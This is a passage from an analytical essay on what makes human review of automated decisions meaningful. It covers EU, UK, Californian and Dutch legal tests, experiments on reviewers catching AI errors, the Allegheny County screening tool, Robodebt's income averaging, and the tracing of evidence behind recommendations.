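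The fourth paragraph describes the reviewer. So far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must supply the system in a form that enables the people overseeing it to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected results;
- remain aware of automation bias, especially if the system makes recommendations;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
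- intervene, or bring it safely to a halt with a stop button or something similar.

A fifth paragraph adds a two-person check for certain biometric systems.

This is much more detailed than anything in the GDPR, and it covers a good deal of what Sterz and colleagues call causal power and epistemic access. The clause on automation bias is the weakest, because a provider might satisfy it with a page in the manual, and a reviewer who knows about the bias can still give in to it. The article also focuses on understanding the system rather than the person whose case it is. A reviewer could know how a credit model works and where it tends to fail without having seen the application.

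Article 26 covers how deployers use a system, which providers cannot control. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If they control the input data, they must ensure that it is relevant and sufficiently representative. They must monitor the system, report risks and serious incidents, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. They must tell people when a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* treats the requirements for competence, training and authority as an advance on the GDPR, which introduced the idea of meaningful involvement to Europe but was less specific about who should provide it.

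Neither article limits how many cases a reviewer can handle in an hour. A broad reading of "support" might include time. But Article 26 preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources, and a deployer could rely on that to justify giving one well-trained, fully authorised employee a thousand files a day.

These requirements are not yet binding, because a 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for systems in areas such as benefits, hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI that forms part of regulated products such as medical devices. Courts have therefore not had to decide what "effectively" requires. Until the duties apply, Article 22 and the guidelines on it are the main EU-wide rules on what counts as real human review.

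### What the reviewer must know, see and be allowed to do

Three newer texts try to pin down real involvement.

California's test is the most compact. The state's rules on automated decisions do not apply to a business if a human reviewer meets three requirements, which Faegre Drinker quote in full. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. Lowenstein Sandler's *Automated decision making under the microscope* (2025) reports that the agency's board approved the rules on 24 July 2025. The duties on automated decisions apply from January 2027.

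The Dutch regulator (AP) published its guidance a day before the Californian vote. In its draft, *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), the AP had observed that nobody had yet fully defined meaningful intervention. The final version has four parts, covering people, technology and design, process, and governance. It is guidance on Article 22, not a separate law, but it comes from the regulator that fined Uber.

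In the United Kingdom, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the British version of Article 22. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Act does not define "meaningful", but anyone deciding whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision came from profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. A minister can also make regulations specifying kinds of case that do or do not have meaningful human involvement. A minister could use this power to close loopholes quickly, or to make a weak check legally sufficient without changing what the reviewer does.

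The texts require different kinds of competence. California requires a reviewer who can interpret the output, for example someone who knows whether a score of 31 is a probability or a rank. The Article 29 Working Party calls for someone competent to change the decision, which in a benefits office would mean knowing the benefit rules. A reviewer needs both skills, because a data analyst who understands the score may not know whether a claimant qualifies for an exemption, and an experienced caseworker may mistake a low-confidence prediction for an established fact. The AI Act's requirement of competence and training is broad enough to cover both skills but doesn't mention either.

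The rules are more alike in what information they require reviewers to consider. California requires the reviewer to look at relevant information besides the output, and the Dutch guidance requires attention to all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. A loan officer who sees only the number 31 and a recommendation to decline would fail both tests and the EU guidelines. So would a caseworker who checks the figures the model used but has no way to learn of a recent bereavement. These tests don't specify who decides what is relevant. If the deployer's software selects which documents appear on the screen, a reviewer may read everything available and still miss a relevant page.

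Nearly every test includes authority, usually as the power to change the decision. None deals properly with a reviewer who has that power but suffers for using it. The Polish job advisers whose managers prohibited overrides plainly lacked authority, but a court would find it harder to judge those whose managers only discouraged overrides. The Spanish regulator AEPD's *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions* might help, since it requires participation to be active and have "a certain degree of relevance and capacity". An adviser who expects a reprimand for every override arguably has little capacity, but that reading stretches the wording, which is rather vague.

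In the EU, a decision with only a sham reviewer is unlawful unless an exception applies. In the UK, many such decisions have been lawful since new rules took effect on 5 February 2026, as long as the deployer offers safeguards (Leiu, 2026, *Automated decision-making*). It must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and get a human to intervene. The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes this as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy, *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*). The change makes it easier for a deployer to admit that software decides, because it can do so and offer a proper appeal. It also shifts work to the person affected, who has to notice that something is wrong and complain.

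### Time and proof

Time gets the least attention of any requirement, although a reviewer with twelve seconds per case cannot make much use of competence or information. Only the Dutch guidance mentions that time pressure can undermine a review; in the other texts, this has to be inferred. Under the Californian definition, a business's written policy could comply with each of the three requirements without mentioning workload, although a court might well accept the argument that a reviewer with no time to "review and analyze" the output does not meet the definition.

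Proof of real human involvement is even scarcer. The Article 29 Working Party wants a record of how far humans take part and at what stage, but such a record doesn't show that the process works. Logs kept under the AI Act may show what the system did, and perhaps when someone overrode it, but not whether anyone read the file. Under the GDPR, deployers have a general duty to be able to demonstrate that they comply. The Uber appeal shows how this duty can hurt a company that has a procedure but no evidence of its effects.

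British practice suggests that many deployers don't know what counts as meaningful human involvement. A draft impact assessment by the ICO (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement it inconsistently. On 31 March 2026, the regulator opened a consultation on new guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), which includes material on how to tell whether a process falls within the new rules. In *AI and recruitment*, the law firm Edwin Coe expected the final text later in the year, followed by a statutory code of practice.

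The table compares what each text expressly requires. "Not stated" means a court or regulator would have to infer the requirement from something else.

| Test | Competence | Information | Authority | Time | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines on Article 22 (Article 29 Working Party) | Competence to change the decision | All relevant data | To change the decision | Not stated | Record of how far and when humans take part |
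| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Competence and training | The system's limits and how to read its output | To override, reverse or stop | Not stated, though reviewers need "support" | System logs |
| Dutch guidance on Article 22 | Needed | Relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs | Needed | Time pressure recognised as a problem | General GDPR duty to demonstrate compliance |
| UK *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* | Not stated | Not stated, but the extent of profiling counts | Not stated | Not stated | General duty to demonstrate compliance |
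| California's "human involvement" | Able to interpret and use the output | The output and other relevant information | To make or change the decision | Not stated | Not stated in the definition |

### Taking part and making a difference

Suppose two benefit offices use the same system and have identical policies. In both, trained caseworkers see the full file and have the authority to override. Someone slips 100 wrong recommendations into each office's workload. One office catches 70 and the other catches 5. Unless a difference in workload explains the gap, both offices would get the same verdict on every test in the table, because the tests cover who the reviewer is and what they can do. None of them measures how many wrong recommendations the reviewers catch, which is the difference that matters most to claimants.

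An arrangement that works can also fail the tests. A lender might let its system approve and reject small loans by itself, while a team of experts studies the results every day, finds groups of applicants whom the system treats wrongly, and reopens their cases. The team might prevent more wrongful refusals than tired loan officers reviewing each application would. But the lender's decisions are solely automated under both Article 22 and its British replacement because no human takes part in the individual decisions, while a lender that used the tired officers would have a better chance of falling outside those rules.

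A participation test is defensible as a rule about how to treat individuals. Article 22 gives a right to each person, and a court can learn little about one person's case from an office's catch rate, because even an excellent office can assign a reviewer who doesn't read the file. Statistical monitoring also does nothing for dignity. But a participation test is much weaker as evidence that reviewers catch mistakes, which is what deployers usually imply when they announce that a human checks every decision.

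The AI Act comes closer to requiring results. Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", a word that EDPS ties to outcomes. Yet the article doesn't specify what share of errors overseers must catch or how often they may wrongly override the system, and a provider can comply by making good oversight possible. The Amsterdam appeal judges, applying the older and vaguer law, came nearest to a practical test when they looked for cases in which contact with a driver had determined the outcome. Uber had described its procedure and the people who carried it out, but it had no figures to show that they ever affected a decision.

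## How well reviewers catch a system's errors

Researchers can produce the kind of figures that Uber lacked by giving reviewers recommendations known to be wrong and counting how many they correct. Reviewers mostly do poorly in these tests. They do better in some real workplaces than in most experiments, and the reasons for the difference are more useful than any single catch rate.

### Physicians and a failing heart-sound tool

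Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 physicians and final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI tool. Eighteen participants (about 38%) were students, and another 19 were still working under supervision. The researchers told everyone that the tool had scored 96% in validation, then made it less accurate as the test went on. It was right about nine of the first ten sounds, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten. In the last block, they also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

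Participants classified 81.45% of the sounds correctly in the first block and 58.33% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so participants caught 58.33% of the tool's errors there, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In the two middle blocks, they were more accurate than the tool, which was right 60% and 50% of the time, but less accurate than physicians working without it.

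In the first block, the tool alone would have scored 90%, but participants got nearly two sounds in ten wrong on average. The tool's wrong advice can explain at most one of those two errors, so participants must have rejected some of its correct advice.

Half the participants had to classify each sound and rate their confidence before they saw the tool's answer, and could then revise. The researchers expected this to help because it makes reviewers think first, a design known as cognitive forcing, but overall it made no difference to accuracy. In the last block, the group that saw the tool's answer first was more accurate (64.58% against 52.08%). With 24 people in each group, this is weak evidence that forcing does harm, but better evidence that it doesn't reliably improve accuracy.

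In the forced group, the accuracy of participants' first answers did not fall significantly from block to block, so tiredness or harder recordings can't explain the decline in their final answers. Instead, they too often gave up a right answer for the tool's wrong one. Their confidence in their first answers still dropped, and it dropped sooner than their trust in the tool. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led physicians to doubt themselves when they should have doubted the tool.

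Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the tool had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 37.5% said they had noticed. This is a problem for any hospital that relies on its clinicians to report a faulty tool, because a physician can override several bad recommendations and still think of them as isolated errors.

### One dangerous command

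The largest recent test of human approval comes from software development. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user to approve each command before running it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used the agent in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command.

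Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. An automated check blocked the same commands in 937 cases, or 89%. Testers refused just six commands that the check let through, so combining their refusals with the check would have raised the total only to 943.

Testers also got worse as a session went on, stopping about 17% of the dangerous commands early and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. Unlike Bainbridge's operators, they had to decide on every request, but this evidently gives little protection when a decision takes one click and the last fifty requests were harmless.

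Anthropic tested its own product and published the result in the announcement that made the automated check the default. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose from a bad command. The comparison covers only catch rates, with no false override rate for the experiment. The 13.6% score is still poor, but these limits make the gap between person and machine harder to interpret. Approving an agent's commands is also very different from deciding whether someone gets a benefit, where a file takes longer to read and the reviewer knows that a person is waiting.

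Anthropic's figures on ordinary use are more hopeful in one respect. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, but only 3% of its requests to run a single command. A rejected plan is not necessarily a caught error, since the user may just want something else. Still, people seem more willing to disagree with the agent about what they want done than about a single command.

### Training, experience and feedback

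A deployer might respond to results like these by training its reviewers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a study of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

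Physicians given chatbot recommendations of which half were flawed scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for those given only sound ones, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time, against 90.5%. Because these averages include cases with sound recommendations, the harm in the flawed cases was probably greater than they suggest. Using the chatbot was optional, but about 70% of each group used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

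The trial shows that flawed advice can still mislead trained physicians. It can't show that the course was useless, because every participant had taken it, or that flawed advice was worse than no advice, because every participant was offered advice.

Experience makes a clearer difference. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives figures for the mammogram experiment in which radiologists of all experience levels showed automation bias. The 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly and very experienced readers 82.3%. When it was wrong, those figures fell to 19.8% and 45.5%, so even the very experienced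 readers missed over half of the errors.

Feedback should also help reviewers catch errors, since it shows them when the system is wrong. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* with 105 physicians who treated 60 fictitious patients for an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled each patient as having high or low sensitivity to a drug. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. After each decision, the physician learned whether the patient had recovered.

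The physicians gave the drug to 89.3% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 55.7% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct rating was 50 for both. They probably overrated the drug for the first group because they so rarely withheld it from those patients. Each physician had only about three untreated patients in that group for comparison, too few to show how many would have recovered anyway. Reviewers can learn from outcomes only if they sometimes act against the system's advice. A benefits office that refuses nearly every flagged claim will have the same trouble identifying its mistaken refusals.

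### The early promise of cognitive forcing

Much of the hope for cognitive forcing goes back to *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). In the experiment, online workers saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions and explained them, but it identified the right ingredient only 75% of the time. Some participants simply saw the suggestion and explanation, others used designs that interrupted them, for example by making them wait for the suggestion, and a third group had no AI. The analysis covered 199 people.

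The table gives the share of answers that picked the right ingredient to replace.

| Help given | All questions | Questions the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| AI suggestion with explanation | 56% | 8% |
| The same, with cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% |

Forcing more than tripled the rate at which people caught the AI's errors, without lowering overall accuracy. But people who had never seen the AI did much better on the questions it got wrong, so forcing removed only part of the AI's harmful effect. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers (the right ingredient and the best replacement) from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy effortful thinking, but the rise among those who don't was too small to distinguish from chance.

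Later results have narrowed the claim. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment on psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence, in which three kinds of cognitive forcing did not reduce bias from AI recommendations among 373 participants. Participants who dislike effortful thinking again benefited least. The heart-sound study found no benefit among physicians.

The difference probably depends on how easily people can confirm their own answer. Each meal contained one ingredient with far more carbohydrate than the rest, and the AI's mistake was to overlook it. Someone who had already spotted the rice could see the mistake. Someone who hears a faint murmur can't confirm it as easily. Forcing ensures that reviewers form their own opinion, but it gives them no reason to trust that opinion over a tool they believe is 96% accurate.

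Requiring a first judgement may still be worthwhile. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that it could help physicians keep their diagnostic skills, though it would take extra time. It also leaves a record of what people thought before the machine influenced them. Without that record, the heart-sound study could not have ruled out fatigue.

### Errors caught and errors added

A reviewer who catches errors can still make decisions worse overall. Suppose a system is wrong in 10 cases out of 100 and reviewers catch half of those, a gain of 5. If they also wrongly change 6% of the 90 correct recommendations, they lose 5.4, and the review has done slightly more harm than good. Where a decision has only two possible answers, review improves accuracy only if

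catch rate × share of recommendations that are wrong > false override rate × share that are right.

As a system becomes more accurate, it gets harder for reviewers to correct more errors than they introduce. If the system is wrong in only 2 cases out of 100, the same reviewers correct 1 error and introduce nearly 6.

Experiments suggest that people working with AI often do worse than the better of the two would alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, measuring differences in standard deviations to compare tasks scored in different ways. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but fell 0.23 short of whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. The shortfall was 0.27 for tasks that involved choosing among fixed options, as most official decisions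 do.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 where people were better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 where the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks that one research team ran in the same way. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI scored 73%, people 55% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. If so, Bainbridge's "impossible task" is a real problem wherever a system does the job better than its reviewers.

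That analysis mostly covered older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated it for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. The overall pattern held across 420 papers. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53. In the smaller set of comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

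Explanations made no detectable difference in 2024, but in the newer studies they were associated with larger gains over people alone. On tasks where people are better, combinations no longer beat people alone by a wide margin. The newer analysis also found better results where people and AI handled separate parts of a task, but most review doesn't work that way. All these comparisons are exploratory, because experiments that differ in one respect usually differ in several others.

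Most of these experiments tested whether AI helps people do a task, and they measured speed and creative quality as well as accuracy. Few were designed to test oversight. The experiments are good evidence that a person working with a machine does not always outperform the machine alone, but they are a poor guide to how many errors a particular office will catch.

### The call screeners of Allegheny County

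In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county began showing these call screeners a risk score from 1 to 20, which a model calculated from public records on the family. The county later discovered that the software had been feeding the model false zeros for some inputs, so screeners had seen wrong scores in some cases, although most were only slightly off.

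De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated the correct scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions. Among cases that showed a score between 11 and 15, screeners sent almost 60% for investigation when the correct score was higher than the one shown, and around 30% otherwise. If screeners had simply followed the scores shown, the two rates would have been about the same. Their suspicions were often right. Among the families investigated, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15% of the others in the band.

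Scores that were too high could be harder to override, because the highest scores triggered a flag, and screeners needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate a flagged case. Screeners sent 66% of all flagged cases for investigation but only 57% of those flagged by mistake. De-Arteaga and colleagues took the lower rate as a sign that screeners were resisting the error.

A later, stricter analysis by the same researchers, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), complicates that reading. Wrongly flagged cases seemed more likely to be investigated than similar cases with no flag, and less likely to turn out to need an investigation. This points towards automation bias, but with only 41 wrongly flagged cases the evidence is inconclusive. There is strong evidence that screeners noticed danger when the score was too low, but it is much less certain that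 they could dismiss a false alarm, particularly when doing so meant going to a supervisor.

The fault also did not affect families at random. Those whose scores came out too low may have been at greater risk than even the correct score indicated. This makes it impossible to measure reliably how often screeners caught errors, but they must still have been responding to something besides the displayed score.

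The screeners also reduced a racial disparity in investigations. If the county had investigated the same number of cases purely by score, it would have investigated 66% of those involving Black children and 51% of the rest. With screeners deciding, it investigated 62% and 53%.

A randomised trial elsewhere in child protection supports the more optimistic view. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports that giving workers an algorithm's risk assessments reduced hospital admissions for child injuries by 21%. The workers did not follow the predictions mechanically, and notes from their discussions suggest that the algorithm drew their attention to other information. Grimon and Mills estimate that workers using the algorithm would do better than the algorithm alone.

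Reviewers can also be independent of a score because they ignore it. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded middling scores and paid attention to extreme ones. In such an office, a middling score would have little effect, whether it was right or wrong.

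### What the screeners had

The screeners' main advantage was independent information. They had heard the call, and they could open the family's records, where the entries were still correct even though the fault had corrupted the score. The physicians in the heart-sound study had only the recording that the tool was supposedly judging, along with the patient's age group and sex, so any disagreement was between two interpretations of the same sound. Uber's team in Kraków had not spoken to the drivers, so its position was closer to the physicians' than to the screeners'.

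But information alone is not enough. Anthropic's testers could see the whole dangerous command, and 86% approved it. They could get through a session without reading the requests, whereas a screener could hardly handle a call without listening to it. People seem to catch errors best when their ordinary work gives them a view of the case before they can rely on the system's advice. Cognitive forcing tries to produce such a view artificially, but it gives people no new facts to support it.

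De-Arteaga and colleagues point to other possible causes. Many of the screeners had learned the job before the score existed, so they knew how to read the raw records. Staff who start after such a tool arrives may not acquire that skill. Bainbridge had the same worry about the second generation of plant operators. The tool also showed only the score, without its inputs. Seeing the inputs might have helped someone spot the false zeros, or it might have persuaded screeners that they no longer needed to open the records.

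It may also have helped that the score covered only part of what the screeners had to consider. It estimated the chance that a child would later be removed from home or be the subject of another call, and screeners had to weigh that against what the caller had told them and any recent investigation. They could decide against the score without believing it was wrong. A physician who hears a murmur after the tool has reported a normal heart can't disagree with the tool without believing it is wrong.

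It is unclear which of these advantages mattered most, because the researchers studied the fault after it occurred and could not vary one condition at a time. The screeners' good judgement on individual calls also doesn't show that they noticed the malfunction. De-Arteaga and colleagues discuss what might have helped screeners detect it, but report no evidence that any of them did.

### What laboratory tasks cannot show

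Laboratory studies may overstate how well reviewers catch errors, because errors are common in them. The systems were wrong about 12 of the last 40 mammograms, half of the cases in one arm of the Pakistani trial, and all of the last ten heart sounds. A deployed system that failed this often would probably not stay in use for long. Reviewers have less reason to stay alert when errors are rare. Anthropic's test had one dangerous command per session, and its catch rate was among the lowest.

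Laboratory studies disadvantage reviewers in some ways. A physician judging a case on a laptop cannot examine the patient, read the notes or ask a colleague, and nobody is harmed if the answer is wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that people may treat a hypothetical call differently from a real allegation of child abuse, and that it would be unethical to test this by deliberately corrupting the scores in real cases.

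Experiments are also too short to show whether a reviewer who uses the same system for a year learns where it fails or gradually loses the ability to work without it.

The great advantage of experiments is that the researchers know the right answer. In Allegheny County, by contrast, the outcome data covered only the cases that screeners sent for investigation. When screeners wrongly dismissed a call, nobody visited the family, so the data didn't include the mistake.

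## Seeing the evidence behind a recommendation

The call screeners in Allegheny County could work around a faulty score because they could open a family's records and read the entries that the software had turned into zeros. Many reviewers see only what the deployer puts on their screen. To judge a recommendation, they need its evidence path, the traceable chain from source records to recommendation, including each processing step and the system version.

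### The links in the path

Suppose a loan officer sees a score of 31 out of 100 and a recommendation to decline. The score is based on source records, such as a credit agency's account history and the applicant's payslips. The officer needs to see each record's date, who supplied it, whom it concerns and what period it covers, because a list of missed payments might belong to someone else with the same name, or describe debts the applicant has since cleared.

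Software rarely uses records exactly as they arrive. A transformation is any step that turns records into the figures the system uses, such as adding up several accounts, converting yearly income to monthly income, or replacing a blank with a zero. The path should show the value before and after each transformation.

The rule or model version identifies the software and settings that handled the case. If the software applies legislation, the path must also identify the version of the law. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about Australian federal agencies, examined benefit cancellations that may have been unlawful. The report, *Automation in the TCF*, is subtitled "when the law is changed but the system isn't". A reviewer who checked only that the approved software was running would not have known that the law had changed.

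The path should next show the factors that moved the score or, in a system that works with text, the passages it used. It should also give the uncertainty of the result. If a third of applicants who score around 31 repay their loans, the officer should know that. The path ends with the output, meaning the score, the threshold and the recommendation as the officer saw them.

For a complex model, the account of which factors mattered is usually approximate. The other links in the path from evidence to recommendation can be exact, and someone can test them by running the same version on the same inputs and checking whether the score is the same. Even a complete path covers only what the system used. It can't include a bereavement that nobody recorded, but it can show that the system had no information about the applicant's circumstances after a certain date.

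### Why an explanation is not enough

An explanation describes why a system produced its result. It can be plausible, and even accurate, without showing where the underlying data came from. One common method changes the inputs slightly and lists the changes that affect the score most. The loan officer might then read that recent missed payments lowered the score. That could correctly describe the model's calculation even if the missed payments were someone else's, and the officer could discover the error only by checking where the record came from.

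### Robodebt's missing fortnights

Australia's Robodebt scheme failed at a single step. Its algorithm was simple by modern standards, and Murray, Cheong and Paterson (2023) argue in *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* that this made its harms entirely predictable. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, explained how the scheme worked in an overview that Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints.

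The Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid benefits, compared the earnings that employers had reported to the tax office with what recipients had declared. If a recipient did not explain a difference, the system divided the employer's figure evenly across the fortnights in the period, often the whole financial year. But by law, entitlement depended on what the person had actually earned in each fortnight.

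Suppose someone earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, loses the job, and spends the next 13 fortnights on benefits with no other income. She correctly declares no income for those fortnights, and her employer correctly reports A$26,000 for the year. Averaging that over 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 for each, including the 13 in which she earned nothing.

The size of the false debt depends on the benefit rules. With a simplified benefit of A$600 a fortnight, which falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$100, the sum is:

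overpayment per fortnight = 0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$100) = A$450

false debt = 13 × A$450 = A$5,850

Robodebt could add a 10% penalty, here A$585, even though she owes nothing. Averaging also halves her apparent income for the months she worked, but this doesn't help her because she claimed no benefit then.

| Link | What the evidence path would have shown |
|---|---|
| Source record | Earnings of A$26,000 from one employer, which is correct |
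| Date and origin | Tax office data for the whole year, with nothing on any single fortnight |
| Transformation | A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight |
| Rule | The law required actual fortnightly income, and the system applied an average |
| Factors used | A$1,000 for each fortnight on benefit, in place of the declared A$0 |
| Uncertainty | Very high, since countless patterns of work add up to A$26,000 |
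| Output | A debt of A$5,850 plus the penalty |

The transformation exposes the error. A reviewer who checked only the source record would have been reassured, because the tax office would have confirmed the A$26,000. Testing the debt calculator would not have helped either. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration* (2017) notes that the scheme's calculation was the same as before but the information going into it was "qualitatively different".

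A screen comparing declared and averaged income for each fortnight would have shown an averaged figure of exactly A$1,000 in all 26 rows. That pattern would have given a reviewer a good reason to ask for payslips, though it would not have proved an error, because some people do earn the same amount every fortnight.

### How much human checking remained

Accounts of the human role in Robodebt differ. The EDPS says employees processed notices without proper review, which suggests that somebody handled each one. The Royal Commission describes much less human involvement.

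Before Robodebt, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. An officer checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if a discrepancy remained, required the employer to give more specific pay information. Under Robodebt, the department wanted an online system to handle most cases, with the aim of reducing "(and preferably obviat[ing]) human involvement" on its side. Once the online phase was fully running in September 2016, about 20,000 letters went out each week. Murray and colleagues quote the Commission's finding that this phase had "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts".

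The accounts are easier to reconcile if they describe different phases. In 2015 DHS ran a pilot and a manual version in which staff handled the cases. The online system later failed so badly that the department had to bring in many temporary workers to deal with enquiries. The Commission's finding is the best evidence for the online phase. By late January 2017, according to the department's figures, 76% of the people in that phase had debts based on averaging, a total of 99,404 people.

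More staff would not have been enough, because a person who divides A$26,000 by 26 gets the same answer as a computer. The manual version also relied on the tax data when a recipient didn't respond. In the old process, an officer found the missing fortnightly records.

Under Robodebt, recipients had to check the debts themselves, but the debt notices did not explain the calculation. Recipients had to prove what they had earned up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact.

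Outsiders who did see the method had mixed success. In an April 2017 report, *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*, the Commonwealth Ombudsman criticised many technical problems but was satisfied that the system raised accurate debts from the information it had. According to the Royal Commission, the ombudsman chose not to question in the report whether averaging was lawful, and ministers then used the report as proof that it was. Members of the appeals tribunal, looking at individual cases, set debts aside because an average alone could not prove what someone had earned in a given fortnight. DHS corrected those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. Few people noticed because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level.

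The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, shortly before the Federal Court declared that averaged income could not establish a debt. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, puts the number of false debts at 794,000, raised against 526,000 people. An evidence path would have made the fault easy to find in almost any of those files, but the tribunal cases show that finding a fault in one file does not oblige anyone to fix the rest.

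### When reasons make reviewers worse

A deployer with an opaque system may be tempted to attach a written reason to each recommendation. This can make review worse.

Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, gave 220 clinicians descriptions of patients with depression and asked them to choose a treatment. Some descriptions came with a machine learning recommendation and one of several kinds of explanation. The researchers counted a choice as accurate if it matched the consensus of specialists in psychiatric drugs. Overall, clinicians were not significantly more accurate with recommendations than without them. When a recommendation was wrong and its explanation was limited but easy to understand, they were significantly less accurate than they were alone. The study is old, and its explanations were much cruder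 than what a language model can write.

Better-written rationales may add to the problem. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage*, ran a field experiment in which 228 evaluators screened 48 early-stage innovations. Some worked alone, some saw an AI recommendation, and others saw the recommendation with a written rationale. Across 3,002 decisions, evaluators with AI were 19% more likely to side with its recommendation, especially when it was to reject an idea. They agreed more readily when the rationale was persuasive and when it was consistent across criteria.

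Agreeing with the AI was often the right choice, since both groups with AI made better decisions than the people working alone. But evaluators were more inclined to follow an incorrect recommendation if it came with an explanation, according to APH Networks' *When AI explains its decision, humans may stop thinking independently*, which appears to be a later account of the same experiment. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reports that they passed over promising ideas that an expert panel had backed. The panel's view is an imperfect standard, because nobody knows for years whether an innovation was worth supporting.

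Consistency is much weaker evidence that an argument is sound when the argument comes from a language model than when it comes from a colleague. A person who is guessing often contradicts themselves, but a language model can write a coherent case for almost any conclusion. Reading its argument may settle a reviewer's vague doubt before they have opened the file.

These results don't justify removing all explanations. In the newer pooled analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. The record is probably mixed because an explanation helps only if the reviewer can check it against something else. Neither the antidepressant study nor the innovation study compared a rationale with a traceable path, so support for the path comes more from Robodebt and Allegheny County than from trials.

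### Citations and written reasoning

Language models can summarise a case file or draft a recommendation and cite their sources. In a typical design, software searches the file for relevant passages, labels them and adds them to the model's input. The model then attaches one of these labels to each claim it writes. The labels show the reviewer where to check each claim, but the cited passage may not support it.

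Suppose a summary states that a claimant failed to declare earnings in March and cites the benefit office's letter of 4 April. The letter is real and concerns March earnings, but the office was only asking the claimant whether she had any.

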